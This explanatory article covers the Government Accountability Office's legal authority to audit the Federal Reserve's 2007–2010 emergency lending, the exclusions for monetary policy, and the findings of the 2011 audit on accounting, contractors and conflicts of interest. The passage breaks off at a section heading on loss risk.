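# Auditing the Federal Reserve's Emergency Programs and the Audit the Fed Campaign

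## The Federal Reserve's emergency lending and the bodies that audit it

The Federal Reserve System (the Fed) is the central bank of the United States. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010, it lent more than a trillion dollars to banks, securities dealers and a few very large companies, much of it under an emergency power it had not used to make loans since the Great Depression. In July 2010, Congress ordered its own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine those loans. Supporters of the "Audit the Fed" political campaign want GAO to review the Fed's interest-rate decisions as well. The Fed says this would threaten its independence from elected politicians.

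### The Board, the Reserve Banks and the FOMC

The Federal Reserve Board, a federal agency in Washington, supervises twelve regional Reserve Banks, which are federally chartered corporations, not government agencies. The U.S. president appoints the Board's seven governors, and the Senate confirms them. Each Reserve Bank lends to private banks, and the commercial banks in its district elect six of its nine directors. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest-rate policy, consists of the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank and four other Reserve Bank presidents, who take turns.

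The Board reports to Congress, but neither Congress nor the President has to approve its decisions. The Fed covers its costs from its own income, without a budget from Congress, and sends the remainder to the Treasury. A loss on an emergency loan would therefore affect taxpayers indirectly, by reducing the Fed's payment to the Treasury.

### Monetary policy, the discount window and Section 13(3)

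Monetary policy is a central bank's effort to influence the amount and cost of money and credit in an economy. Before the crisis, the FOMC did this mainly by setting a target for the federal funds rate, the rate banks charge one another for overnight loans. To push the rate down, the New York Fed bought Treasury securities from primary dealers, the firms it trades with for this purpose. Its payments added to banks' reserves, which made overnight loans cheaper. Selling securities had the opposite effect.

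The discount window is a standing program that lets a bank short of cash borrow from its Reserve Bank against collateral, usually for a short time and at an above-market rate. Only institutions that take deposits qualify. Many are reluctant to use it because creditors who hear of the loan may see it as a sign of distress.

In 2008, Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed the Board to authorize a Reserve Bank to lend to any individual, partnership or corporation in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Reserve Bank had to be satisfied with the security for the loan and have evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, narrowed this power. According to GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), the report of the audit that Congress ordered, the Board could from then on use Section 13(3) only for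 programs with broad-based eligibility. This rules out loans designed for a single failing firm.

Emergency lending and monetary policy overlap. Every dollar a Reserve Bank lends adds to bank reserves, which the Fed was then using to conduct monetary policy. The New York bank could offset this effect by selling Treasury securities. If the Reserve Banks lent $75 billion to banks, for example, it could sell $75 billion of Treasuries to keep total reserves unchanged. Some of the crisis programs also rested on ordinary powers and needed the FOMC's approval, though most people would call them emergency measures. Anyone who wants to audit emergency lending but not monetary policy therefore has to decide how to separate the two.

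### The crisis, 2007 to 2010

The American housing market had been declining since 2006, and by the summer of 2007 investors no longer knew what many mortgage-related securities were worth. On August 9 the French bank BNP Paribas announced that it could not value some of the assets in three of its funds. The cost of borrowing for a month or longer jumped. The Board cut the discount rate by half a percentage point and offered discount window loans for up to 30 days, but few additional borrowers came at first. In December the Board began to auction loans to many banks at once, partly because it hoped auctions would carry less stigma. That month the FOMC also opened swap lines, which let foreign central banks obtain dollars for banks in their own countries.

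The Board turned to Section 13(3) in March 2008. On March 11 it announced a program to lend Treasury securities to primary dealers, with the first auction scheduled for March 27. Late on Thursday, March 13, the managers of Bear Stearns, one of the largest dealers, told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the firm would probably file for bankruptcy the next day unless the Fed lent it money. On Friday the Board voted to authorize a loan of $12.9 billion, made through JPMorgan Chase's bank, against $13.8 billion of Bear Stearns's assets. Board officials later told GAO that Section 13(3) permitted a direct loan, but that they lent through JPMorgan Chase's bank because the lawyers had prepared the paperwork for that arrangement on Thursday night. The Fed got its money back on Monday, with almost $4 million in interest.

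Over that weekend JPMorgan emerged as the only buyer for Bear Stearns, and its chief executive wanted some of Bear's mortgage assets removed from the balance sheet before the purchase. After a week of renegotiation, the New York Fed created a company, Maiden Lane LLC, to buy them. The New York Fed lent the company $28.82 billion and JPMorgan lent it $1.15 billion, with JPMorgan's loan absorbing losses first. A second team had spent the same weekend preparing a program of overnight loans to all primary dealers. The program opened on Monday, March 17, and lent to ten dealers in its first week.

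The crisis was at its worst in September, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. One day after Lehman's announcement, the Board authorized a credit line of up to $85 billion for the insurer American International Group (AIG), whose trading partners were demanding collateral it could not easily find. Within weeks, the Federal Reserve introduced new facilities, which are lending programs with announced terms, open to borrowers who meet their conditions. Staff at the Boston Reserve Bank worked out the procedures for one of them over a weekend. The table shows GAO's list of the broad programs.

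| Program | Announced | Legal basis | What it did | Peak outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term Auction Facility | Dec. 2007 | Discount window powers | Auctioned loans to banks | $493 billion |
| Dollar swap lines | Dec. 2007 | Section 14 | Supplied dollars to foreign central banks | $586 billion |
| Term Securities Lending Facility | Mar. 2008 | Section 13(3) | Lent Treasury securities to dealers | $236 billion |
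| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Mar. 2008 | Section 13(3) | Lent cash overnight to dealers | $130 billion |
| Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | Sept. 2008 | Section 13(3) | Financed purchases of short-term debt from money market funds | $152 billion |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Oct. 2008 | Section 13(3) | Financed purchases of companies' new short-term debt | $348 billion |
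| Money Market Investor Funding Facility | Oct. 2008 | Section 13(3) | Stood ready to buy from money market funds | Never used |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | Nov. 2008 | Section 13(3) | Lent to investors in securities backed by consumer and business loans | $48 billion |

The programs peaked at different times, so the sum of their peaks does not equal the amount outstanding on any one day. Total loans outstanding across all the emergency programs peaked at more than $1 trillion in late 2008. The Reserve Banks' combined assets grew from about $914 billion at the end of 2007 to more than $2.2 trillion a year later.

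In addition to the facilities, the Board approved commitments to lend to Citigroup and Bank of America, which neither bank drew on, and restructured the aid to AIG more than once. The FOMC also directed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to buy mortgage-backed securities, eventually totaling $1.25 trillion. Congress included that program in the audit too, although it consisted of open market purchases under Section 14 rather than loans. Most of the facilities closed on February 1, 2010.

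The Fed kept borrowers' names confidential until December 2010. Some members of Congress objected to the secrecy and to the programs' loans to a few firms with a seat on a Reserve Bank's board. Those objections explain much of what Congress then asked GAO to examine.

### Who already audits the Fed

The Federal Reserve Act requires the Board to order an annual audit of the Reserve Banks' financial statements by an outside accounting firm. Deloitte & Touche audited the statements throughout the crisis and gave clean opinions for every year from 2007 to 2010, meaning that it considered them free of material error. It judged the statements against accounting principles the Board sets, which differ from the ones American companies use. The audits were harder than usual because the Reserve Banks were carrying out new kinds of transactions while their staff were still writing the procedures for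 them.

Each Reserve Bank also has internal auditors, who report to a committee of its directors rather than to its managers. A division of the Board examines every Reserve Bank annually. The Board's inspector general audits and investigates the Board's programs, including work the Board has delegated to the Reserve Banks, and reports twice a year to the Board's chair and to Congress. Unlike all of these, GAO is an agency of Congress.

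GAO charted which of these bodies had examined each of fifteen programs since 2008. The outside firm had examined all fifteen, the internal auditors eleven, the Board's division ten and the inspector general six. Only the outside firm had examined the commitments to Citigroup and Bank of America, and it had done so only as part of its work on the Reserve Banks' accounts as a whole.

The Fed is audited, but not fully. Federal law bars GAO from auditing monetary policy, and the yearly audit of the Fed's accounts, the only regular audit that reached every program, answers a fairly narrow question.

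### What an audit can establish

In a financial audit, auditors check only whether the accounts fairly state the institution's financial position and whether the controls behind them work. A reckless loan can pass such an audit if the books record it correctly and include a realistic allowance for losses. In a performance audit, they assess how well a program was run. GAO's work on the emergency lending, from August 2010 to July 2011, was a performance audit.

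GAO also writes the rules that government auditors follow, commonly called the Yellow Book. The edition in force is GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which applies to performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025. The revision dealt mostly with how audit organizations manage the quality of their work, and it kept an older scheme under which a complete finding has up to four parts. GAO's *Requirements*, the passage of the standards on evidence and findings, defines them roughly as follows:

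- Criteria are the laws, regulations, contracts, standards or expected results against which the auditor compares what happened.
- The condition is the situation the auditor actually found.
- The cause is whatever accounts for the gap between the condition and the criteria.
- The effect is the consequence of that gap, actual or potential.

In a hypothetical case, a facility's published terms allow a Reserve Bank to lend at most $90 against bonds worth $100. The $10 margin, called a haircut, protects the Reserve Bank if the bonds lose value. An auditor finds that the Reserve Bank lent $95 because a clerk used last month's table of margins. The criterion is the published limit, so the Reserve Bank cannot reasonably dismiss the finding as a matter of opinion. The condition is the $95 loan, the cause is the clerk's use of the outdated table, and the effect is that the Reserve Bank has a $5 cushion,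 half of what it should have.

Without the published limit, the auditor may still think $95 was too much to lend against $100 of bonds. Another person with the same training may think $97 would have been fine in a panic. The auditor's opinion has no better standing than the other person's, because there is nothing to compare the loan with.

Even if the clerk respected the $90 limit, an auditor could still ask whether it was the right limit. If the Board had a written method for setting margins, the auditor could check whether the staff followed it. The next questions are whether the method was sound and whether the Fed should have been lending against such bonds at all. The criteria get vaguer with each question, and for the last one an auditor has little more than the phrase "unusual and exigent circumstances".

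GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, the part of the standards on planning, also says that auditors may use a program's stated purpose and goals as criteria. The Board created the Commercial Paper Funding Facility so that companies could replace their short-term debts as these fell due, and an auditor can find out whether they did. It is harder to establish that the facility was the reason. In October 2008 the Treasury was putting capital into banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, had started to guarantee what became more than $600 billion of financial companies' new debt. The standards point auditors to methods for separating a program's effects from outside influences, but those methods are of very little use when several rescues are running at once.

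The Bear Stearns loan shows the same mixture within a single decision. An auditor can confirm from the records that the Board voted, what collateral the New York bank took, and what evidence it had that the firm could not borrow elsewhere. But nobody can determine from those records whether the firm's collapse would have dragged down other dealers, as the Board feared, because the collapse did not happen. Most of the dispute over auditing the Fed is about which parts of an emergency decision somebody can check afterwards and which parts people can only argue over again.

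GAO's 2011 statement of its objectives follows that division fairly closely. GAO set out to "assess" or "evaluate" accounting controls, contractors, conflicts of interest and collateral, but to "describe" the reasons for creating each program.

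## Setting the scope: what the law lets GAO examine

Congress decides how much of the Fed GAO may examine. It set the main limits in 1978 and loosened them in 2009 and 2010, but it has never given GAO a general power to judge the Fed's lending or interest-rate decisions.

### From voucher checks to the 1978 Act

GAO's first work at the Fed was very limited. Until 1933 it checked the vouchers for the Board's own spending and nothing at the Reserve Banks. The legal basis was a 1914 ruling by the Attorney General that the money the Board collected from the Reserve Banks for its expenses was public money. In the Banking Act of 1933 Congress declared that it was not, and the checks ended. This history comes from the Comptroller General of the time, Elmer Staats (1975), in *H.R. 4316, A Bill to Authorize and Direct the General Accounting Office*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. (GAO was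 called the General Accounting Office until 2004.)

Between 1933 and 1978, GAO had no access to the Fed's lending, its bond purchases or its supervision of banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a briefing for members of Congress updated in 2017, states that GAO was not permitted to audit the Fed in this period. That is nearly right, but GAO did audit work the Reserve Banks did for the Treasury and, from 1966, the destruction of worn-out banknotes, most of which took place at the Reserve Banks. In 1945, when Congress tightened control over government corporations, it considered including the Fed but decided against it. According to Staats, the main reasons were apparently that the Reserve Banks were already under the Board's firm control and that private banks owned all of the Reserve Banks' stock.

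Wright Patman, a Democratic congressman from Texas, spent decades trying to change this. He used his position as head of the House Banking and Currency Committee to keep the Fed in public view. In a study of the Fed published after his death, the Joint Economic Committee (1977) recalled his belief that Americans would demand change once they had the facts.

Bills for a GAO audit of the Fed came up repeatedly. One from 1959 would have covered the whole period from the Fed's founding in 1913 to the end of 1958, and the Comptroller General objected that it would take auditors away from defense spending. GAO took no position on the merits of later bills until 1973, when it first supported an audit. Patman's committee held hearings that year, published as *To Provide for an Audit of the Federal Reserve System* (1973).

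The committee's bill would have required an audit covering at least one year in three. GAO would have had to wait at least a year before examining open market or discount operations that the Board considered sensitive. On May 30, 1974, the House voted 224 to 138 to limit the audit to administrative expenses (Voteview, *93rd Congress > House > Vote 712*), but even this narrower audit did not become law.

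Opponents argued that an audit would undermine the Fed's independence. Staats disagreed, but in 1975 he suggested a compromise. GAO would have access to everything, but the law would forbid it to publish conclusions about the economic effects of the Fed's open market and discount operations. GAO could still report on the operations' efficiency. For example, it could report that the New York Fed had overpaid for bonds because it had asked only one dealer for a price, but not that buying the bonds had caused inflation.

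Congress chose a stricter limit. The bill that became the 1978 Act, as it stood in early 1977, barred GAO from auditing open market transactions. Staats's deputy, Ellsworth Morse (1977), objected in *H.R. 2176, a Bill to Amend the Accounting and Auditing Act* that these were the Fed's largest category of transactions. The Reserve Banks held more than $100 billion of the securities involved, about 80 percent of their combined assets, and he did not see how GAO could audit the Fed satisfactorily without examining them. He repeated the offer to leave out economic effects, but Congress did not accept it.

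The House passed its version by 336 to 24 in October 1977, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 606*. The Senate amended it, and it became law on July 21, 1978, as the *Federal Banking Agency Audit Act* (1978). The exclusions now covered discount window operations, although Morse had listed the Reserve Banks' loans to member banks among the activities GAO could usefully evaluate.

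Staats would have restricted what GAO wrote, but Congress instead restricted what GAO could examine, so GAO could not check even the bookkeeping of an excluded transaction. For everything else, the 1978 Act gave GAO broad access to the Fed's records and gave the Board 30 days to comment on each draft report. GAO used this access to examine bank supervision, check clearing and electronic payments, among other things. It still does such work. The Federal Reserve lists 12 GAO projects involving the Fed that were complete by the end of 2024, with 14 more under way.

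### The four exclusions

The Act's limits are now in section 714 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Money and Finance*. Subsection (b) requires GAO to audit the Board and the Reserve Banks, then lists four subjects that those audits may not include. Together, these four form the monetary policy exclusion.

The law's first exclusion covers transactions for or with foreign central banks, foreign governments and public international lenders. If the Bank of England buys Treasury securities through the New York Fed, GAO may not examine the purchase. Staats had told Congress that such transactions were diplomatically sensitive and that he could accept a limit on reporting them. The exclusion also applies to the swap lines of 2007 to 2010.

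GAO may not audit "deliberations, decisions, or actions on monetary policy matters" either. Under the law, these matters include discount window operations, the reserves of member banks, securities credit (the Board's rules on borrowing to buy securities), interest on deposits and open market operations. The list is broader than most people would expect, because it covers even a discount window loan that keeps one small bank open for a weekend and has no noticeable effect on the money supply.

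A separate clause bars GAO from auditing any transaction made under the direction of the FOMC, whatever its purpose and whatever the auditor wants to know about it. Comptroller General Charles Bowsher showed how much this excluded in *Federal Reserve System Audits* (1993), reporting that about 90 percent of the $368 billion in assets on the Reserve Banks' combined balance sheet had come from FOMC or foreign exchange operations. A House committee had asked him about the New York Fed's daily securities auctions, its currency trading and its safeguards against leaks of inside information. He answered that the limits would seriously hamper any study of these subjects that needed data on actual transactions.

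The last exclusion covers the parts of discussions and communications within the Fed that concern the other three subjects. If a Board economist writes a three-page memo, with two pages on the discount rate and one on the cost of a check-sorting machine, GAO may read the page about the machine.

According to GAO (1980), the agency and the Board had agreed by May 1980 on which records and actions the exclusions covered. In practice, what GAO could examine therefore depended partly on a working arrangement with the body it audited.

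None of the four exclusions mentions emergency lending under Section 13(3), but according to the Congressional Research Service, they were understood to cover it. GAO had no power to audit the Bear Stearns and AIG loans when the Board authorized them in 2008.

### The 2009 change: aid to a single firm

In May 2009 Congress added a provision on Fed audits to a mortgage law, the Helping Families Save Their Homes Act. The new subsection (e) of section 714 lets GAO audit any action the Board takes under Section 13(3) "with respect to a single and specific partnership or corporation", regardless of the four exclusions. GAO could now examine the Maiden Lane companies and the commitments to Citigroup and Bank of America, but still not programs open to many borrowers, such as the Primary Dealer Credit Facility.

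Congress also gave GAO access to records outside the Fed. GAO may inspect the books of companies created for a rescue, such as Maiden Lane LLC, and of firms that received help, to the extent that the books relate to that help. Aid contracts must provide for this access. Without it, GAO might see the New York Fed's file on AIG but not the records AIG used to prepare its requests.

Subsection (e) does not list permitted purposes. Read literally, it would let GAO examine whether the Board should have rescued AIG. That is a broader power than GAO has over any other kind of Fed lending. But Congress prohibited single-firm rescues under Section 13(3) a year after enacting subsection (e), so the subsection now matters mostly for the rescues of 2008 and 2009.

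### The 2010 change: four permitted purposes

The Dodd-Frank Act changed GAO's powers in two ways that people often confuse. Section 1102 gave GAO a permanent power, now in subsection (f) of section 714, to audit certain lending. Section 1109 ordered a one-time audit, which GAO finished in 2011.

Subsection (f) applies to two groups of transactions. One consists of Section 13(3) facilities that are not single-firm aid. The other consists of what the law calls covered transactions, which are discount window loans and open market transactions that meet a definition elsewhere in the Federal Reserve Act. Congress had kept discount loans and bond purchases from GAO since 1978, so this was a real change. But GAO may audit either group "solely for the purposes of assessing" four things:

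- the operational integrity, accounting, financial reporting and internal controls of the facility or transaction;
- how well its security and collateral policies reduce risk to the Reserve Bank and taxpayers;
- whether it "inappropriately favors" particular participants over other eligible institutions;
- the policies for using, choosing and paying outside contractors.

Because of the word "solely", GAO cannot treat the listed purposes as examples. The wording of each purpose also affects what GAO can examine. The test for collateral is risk to the Reserve Bank and taxpayers, so an auditor may ask whether the collateral would have covered a loss. It is harder to fit under that purpose the question of whether stricter terms would have driven away the companies the Board hoped to help.

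The favoritism test compares a borrower with other *eligible* institutions. If a facility is open to banks with more than $10 billion in assets, GAO can examine whether it treated two such banks the same. The test doesn't cover an objection to the threshold from a bank with $9 billion, although that complaint may be more serious.

The Fed calls these reviews "operational audits" in *Is the Fed's emergency lending audited by the Congress?*, a web page for the public last updated in 2017. The term is a reasonable summary of what Congress permitted, but the page's description is narrower than the law. It mentions reviews of operational integrity and collateral but omits those of favoritism and contractors.

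### What the list leaves out

Subsection (f) does not expressly let GAO assess whether the lending was wise, which is its most important omission. It also gives GAO no express power to assess whether the Board had legal authority for a facility, or whether the facility achieved its purpose, charged the right interest rate and closed at the right time. Conflicts of interest are also left out, although Congress included them in the one-time audit.

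Subsection (f) allows a much narrower review than an ordinary GAO audit. Staats described a full audit as having three parts: accounts and compliance with the law, efficiency, and whether a program achieved the results Congress wanted. Subsection (f) covers accounts and some efficiency questions, but not results.

A facility that accepted only Treasury bills as collateral would attract no borrowers, because a company that owns Treasury bills can sell them instead. GAO would probably find sound controls, no risk to taxpayers, no favoritism and proper contracting. If a second facility kept thousands of companies in business but lost $2 billion by valuing collateral carelessly, GAO would criticize it and could be barred from saying that it did more good than the first.

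Congress set this limit because a reviewer who assesses whether a loan was wise may end up replacing the decision-maker's judgment with their own. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the 2010 changes did not authorize policy or economic evaluations of the Fed's monetary actions. The limit does not extend to every emergency decision, however. Elsewhere in banking law, Congress requires GAO to review the basis for a finding that a bank's failure would threaten the financial system.

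### Confidentiality and the release of full reports

GAO must report to Congress within 90 days of completing an audit under subsection (f). The report must leave out borrowers' names, the amounts they borrowed and any details that would identify their collateral. GAO may not give this information even to Congress. In single-firm audits, GAO must protect confidential information from outsiders but may give it to the congressional committees responsible for the Fed.

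The secrecy is temporary. GAO may name a participant once the Board has done so, and it must release the full report on a facility one year after the Board's authorization for the facility ends. If the Board never formally ends a facility, the law treats it as terminated 24 months after its last loan.

Suppose a facility makes its last loan on March 31, 2027. If the Board terminates it on June 30, 2027, GAO must publish the full report on June 30, 2028. If the Board takes no action, the law treats the facility as terminated on March 31, 2029, and the full report is due on March 31, 2030. The Board can therefore delay the full report for up to about three years after the last loan. For discount window loans and open market transactions, GAO must wait for the Board to disclose them, about two years after the transaction. The three Maiden Lane companies are exempt from the secrecy rule.

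The delay is meant to protect borrowers from the stigma of an emergency loan. In 1993 Bowsher had asked Congress to include safeguards if it ever lifted the exclusions. He wanted GAO to keep foreign central banks' identities secret, protect confidential documents and wait before seeing certain confidential information. GAO now lists this advice as implemented by section 1102, although subsection (f) delays publication rather than GAO's access. GAO can start auditing a facility while it is still lending.

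### The one-time audit under section 1109

The permanent power would not have covered everything Congress wanted to know about the crisis, so in section 1109 of the *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* it ordered GAO to audit the assistance provided from December 1, 2007, to July 21, 2010, under a list of named programs and any others created under Section 13(3). GAO had to begin within 30 days of the law's enactment and report within 12 months.

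Congress exempted this audit from section 714(b) "or any other provision of law". Without the exemption, section 714(b) would have barred GAO from examining several of the largest programs. The swap lines were transactions with foreign central banks, the purchases of mortgage-backed securities were open market operations directed by the FOMC, and the Term Auction Facility was part of the discount window.

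The exception did not cover ordinary discount window loans. GAO concluded that it had no authority to review any made before the law took effect, so it left them out. A bank might have borrowed $1 billion at a Term Auction Facility auction in October 2008 and another $1 billion through the regular discount window that week. Both loans would have come from the same Reserve Bank under the same general powers, but GAO could have audited only the first, because Congress had put the Term Auction Facility on its list.

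The one-time audit had the four purposes of subsection (f) and a fifth, assessing whether there were conflicts of interest in how the Fed set up or ran each program. Congress told the Board to publish a "specific rationale" for each program by December 1, 2010, along with the borrowers' names and the loan terms, but it did not ask GAO to assess the reasons for the programs. That is probably why GAO set out to describe the programs' purposes and not to judge them.

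Section 1109 expired when the audit ended. Subsection (f) contains no reference to swap lines, so the exclusion for foreign transactions appears to apply to new swap lines.

### Six questions about one facility

A hypothetical example shows where these limits fall. In a future crisis, the Board uses Section 13(3) to create an Equipment Lease Facility. Any leasing company with an investment-grade credit rating may borrow for 90 days against its leases on trucks and machinery. The interest rate is two percentage points above the federal funds target, and the Reserve Bank hires a private firm to value the leases. The table sorts six questions that GAO might want to ask, based on the text of subsections (b) and (f).

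| Question | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Board have legal authority? | Disputed | Not a listed purpose, though the controls may include legal checks |
| Was the collateral adequate? | Permitted | Collateral policy is a listed purpose |
| Did the facility favor certain borrowers? | Permitted | Favoritism among eligible institutions is a listed purpose |
| Did the Reserve Bank choose the valuation firm properly? | Permitted | Contractor policy is a listed purpose |
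| Was the interest rate right? | Disputed | GAO may check how staff applied the rate, but the level is not a listed purpose |
| Should the Fed have lent at all? | Barred | No listed purpose covers it |

GAO could argue that it has legal authority to review whether the Board complied with Section 13(3), because it has a general duty to audit the Board, the four exclusions do not mention that section, and any normal audit covers compliance with the law. The Board could reply that the exclusions have long been understood to cover emergency lending and that "solely" limits GAO to the listed purposes. GAO could more easily defend checking whether the Board voted and whether staff kept the required evidence, since these are controls on the facility. Reviewing whether conditions were "unusual and exigent" would be harder to defend because it is much closer to reviewing the decision to lend.

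GAO could also review how the Fed applied the interest rate, but the Board has the stronger argument against a review of the rate's level. If one company paid two points and another eligible company paid one and a half, GAO could ask about favoritism. If staff used last week's federal funds target, that would be a control failure. An auditor might argue that charging three points would have protected taxpayers by bringing in more money to offset losses, but the purpose in the law is limited to "security and collateral policies", and the price of Fed credit is close to the center of monetary policy.

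GAO could report the Board's stated reasons for lending and conditions in the leasing market at the time, as it did for the 2008 programs. It could add that the collateral was sound and that only three companies borrowed. Congress would have to decide for itself whether the facility had been a good idea.

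## Carrying out the 2011 audit: controls, contractors, conflicts and fairness

GAO found no significant accounting problem in the emergency programs, no losses on the programs that had closed, and no sign that the Reserve Banks had set out to favor particular borrowers. But it found that for some important decisions, the Fed had no written rules or could not produce a written reason. GAO's seven recommendations all deal with such gaps.

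GAO's staff worked from the Fed's documents, its loan data and interviews with officials. Before using the data, they asked the Reserve Banks in writing how the banks had collected it and kept it accurate. The staff then examined five subjects: accounting, contractors, conflicts of interest, the risk of losses and the treatment of borrowers.

### Accounting controls

GAO examined whether Deloitte, the Fed's outside auditor, had good grounds for its clean opinions, rather than auditing the accounts again. GAO's staff read Deloitte's plans, its memos on difficult accounting questions, and the results of its tests of controls and account balances, and compared them with professional auditing standards. They also checked whether Deloitte had considered independent reports on the outside firms that kept records or held securities for some of the programs.

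Deloitte had judged the Reserve Banks' controls against a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). Under this framework, managers must identify risks, set up safeguards such as approvals and reconciliations, and monitor whether the safeguards work. Deloitte found some weaknesses and reported them to the managers, but none that made serious accounting errors likely. The Fed's internal auditors, the Board's own reviewers and the inspector general reported no significant accounting problems either. GAO made no recommendation on accounting.

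This result depends on testing by Deloitte and Reserve Bank managers. Deloitte tested the riskiest controls itself, but for others it repeated a sample of the managers' tests or accepted their results. GAO then reviewed Deloitte's papers. It could see whether Deloitte had skipped a necessary test, but it would probably have missed an error in a transaction that nobody had sampled. However, with 12 months to cover more than a dozen programs, GAO could hardly have redone four years of financial audits.

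### Contractors

The Reserve Banks paid contractors $659.4 million under 103 contracts from 2008 through 2010. GAO collected payment data for all the contracts. It also read the files on how the Reserve Bank had chosen the firm for each contract that was worth more than $500,000 or important to a program.

Most of the contractor fees were for the rescues of individual firms, because the Reserve Banks did not have enough experts to value and manage the assets of Bear Stearns and AIG. The asset manager BlackRock received $181.8 million for its work on the three Maiden Lane companies. The ten largest contracts accounted for 74 percent of all fees, and the New York Fed awarded eight of them without competition. It usually justified this by saying there was no time. For example, it chose the investment firm PIMCO to manage the Commercial Paper Funding Facility's purchases one day after announcing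 the facility, and PIMCO worked for three weeks before signing its final contract.

GAO first tested the awards against the New York Fed's own purchasing policy, Operating Bulletin 10, and found that they complied. The policy allowed staff to skip competition in an emergency if they wrote a memo explaining why. GAO then compared the policy with the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs purchasing by federal executive agencies but does not apply to the Reserve Banks. Even in an emergency, a federal agency must seek as many offers as practicable and record what it did to promote competition, and its emergency contracts generally may not run for more than a year. The New York Fed's policy had no such requirements. Some of the bank's largest contracts had lasted more than two years, and a few could have run for as long as ten.

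The accounting firm Ernst & Young received a $10.7 million no-bid contract to examine assets for Maiden Lane and later another, eventually worth $70.9 million, for similar work on the AIG rescue. The New York Fed preferred firms that already knew the work because they could start faster. That is a good reason in the first week of a crisis but a much weaker one a year later. GAO noted that some contracts combined services needed at different times and with different urgency. The New York Fed could have hired a firm overnight for the first task and invited bids for the rest. When it bought mortgage-backed securities, it chose investment managers competitively and awarded the contracts in as few as four weeks.

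GAO did not conclude that the New York Fed had overpaid. Staff had negotiated some of the largest fees down, and AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America had to reimburse $257.2 million of the fees. In several other programs, the fees came out of program income, which reduced what the New York Fed received.

The $659.4 million also excludes payments to some firms that did essential work. JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon, the clearing banks for the loans to primary dealers, carried out the transactions and held the collateral. The dealers paid the two banks, and Reserve Bank officials did not know how much.

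### Conflicts of interest among staff

A federal criminal law prohibits Reserve Bank employees from working on matters that would directly and predictably affect their own investments. The New York Fed's code of conduct also restricted investments in banks, because banks were its usual borrowers. The code had no equivalent restriction on investments in companies such as AIG or General Electric, which received emergency assistance in 2008.

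GAO examined the code, the guidance that the New York Fed issued during the crisis, and some waivers that let employees keep investments related to their work. On September 19, 2008, three days after the Board authorized the AIG credit line, the New York Fed's president granted a waiver to a senior official who had investments in both AIG and General Electric. The chief ethics officer had recommended the waiver because the official's work was critical, the two investments made up less than 5 percent of the official's financial holdings, and the AIG investment was very small. Selling might also have violated securities law, since the official had inside information. The official could advise on both companies, but the president was to make the final decisions.

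GAO did not assess whether this or any other waiver was appropriate, saying that each required subjective judgment. It instead examined whether the code still suited a Reserve Bank that might have to lend to almost any large company. Its criterion came from the COSO framework, under which managers should reconsider controls when conditions change. The federal Office of Government Ethics also warns in its guidance that a waiver can be unwise when the matter is controversial, even if the investment is small.

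Board staff replied that nobody could list in advance all the companies that might need help in a crisis. This objection is fair, since few people in 2007 would have listed General Electric. But GAO was also right that in a crisis officials may have to decide before there is time to review a conflict properly. The New York Fed had already restricted investments without a complete list. In the fall of 2008, it prohibited all employees from making new investments in certain nonbank holding companies. It also told staff on two of the programs not to buy or sell related securities until 90 days after the program ended.

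### Conflicts of interest among contractors

BlackRock and PIMCO managed assets for the New York Fed while also managing similar assets for other clients. A firm in this position could favor one client over another, or profit from knowing what the New York Fed was about to buy. The New York Fed's lawyers put safeguards into the contracts, such as separate teams, limits on who could see confidential information, and restrictions on employees' personal trading. But the New York Fed had no comprehensive written guidance on which safeguards a contract should include.

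GAO used the Treasury's Troubled Asset Relief Program, the government's main program for investing in banks, as a comparison. In December 2008, GAO had recommended that the Treasury set up a system for managing its contractors' conflicts of interest, and the Treasury issued interim rules the next month. Contractors had to submit a detailed written plan for handling conflicts, certify that their information was complete, and report new conflicts as they arose.

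After reading the same recommendation, the New York Fed wrote to 13 contractors in December 2008, asking them to disclose any conflicts and explain how they would handle them. Only five replied in writing, and only a few of the replies included a detailed plan. One firm, which held assets for several programs, wrote that it knew of no potential conflicts for itself or its affiliates. An affiliate of the firm began borrowing from one of those programs the same month. The New York Fed's ethics officer learned of the loans almost two years later, on December 1, 2010, when the Board published the borrowers' names. New York Fed officials considered the risk low because the firm's work was mostly administrative, and they noted that it had barriers to keep program information from the affiliate.

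The New York Fed's inspections of its contractors also came late. In June 2009 it asked audit firms to bid for the work, and it hired KPMG. Some of KPMG's reviews took place 12 to 14 months into a contract, when borrowing from the programs was already falling and it was too late to prevent any misuse of information in the contract's first year. KPMG found that the contractors generally had comprehensive compliance programs, but that some relied on their existing information barriers instead of creating separate ones for the New York Fed's work. Some contractors could also have tightened their limits on employee trading. GAO found no case in which a contractor's conflict had compromised a program's goals.

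### Reserve Bank directors

JPMorgan's chief executive was a director of the New York Fed while his bank was borrowing from the emergency programs and working for them as a contractor. Lehman Brothers' chief executive was also a director. GAO read the minutes of board meetings in New York and Boston and found that directors generally discussed the programs only after the Fed had announced them. Directors did not authorize programs, set their terms or approve borrowers. However, New York Fed staff consulted some directors' companies, along with others, when designing programs. Borrowers with a connection to a director received the same terms as everyone else.

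GAO examined the directors more fully in *Federal Reserve Bank Governance*, a separate report published in October 2011. The report covered the case of Stephen Friedman, who chaired the New York Fed's board and was also a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs. He held one of the seats reserved for people who represent the public and own no bank stock. When Goldman became a bank holding company in September 2008, he no longer met the requirements. The New York Fed asked the Board for a waiver and received it in January 2009. While the request was pending, Friedman bought more Goldman shares. GAO recommended that the Board require every Reserve Bank to adopt a documented process for requesting such waivers.

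### The risk of losses

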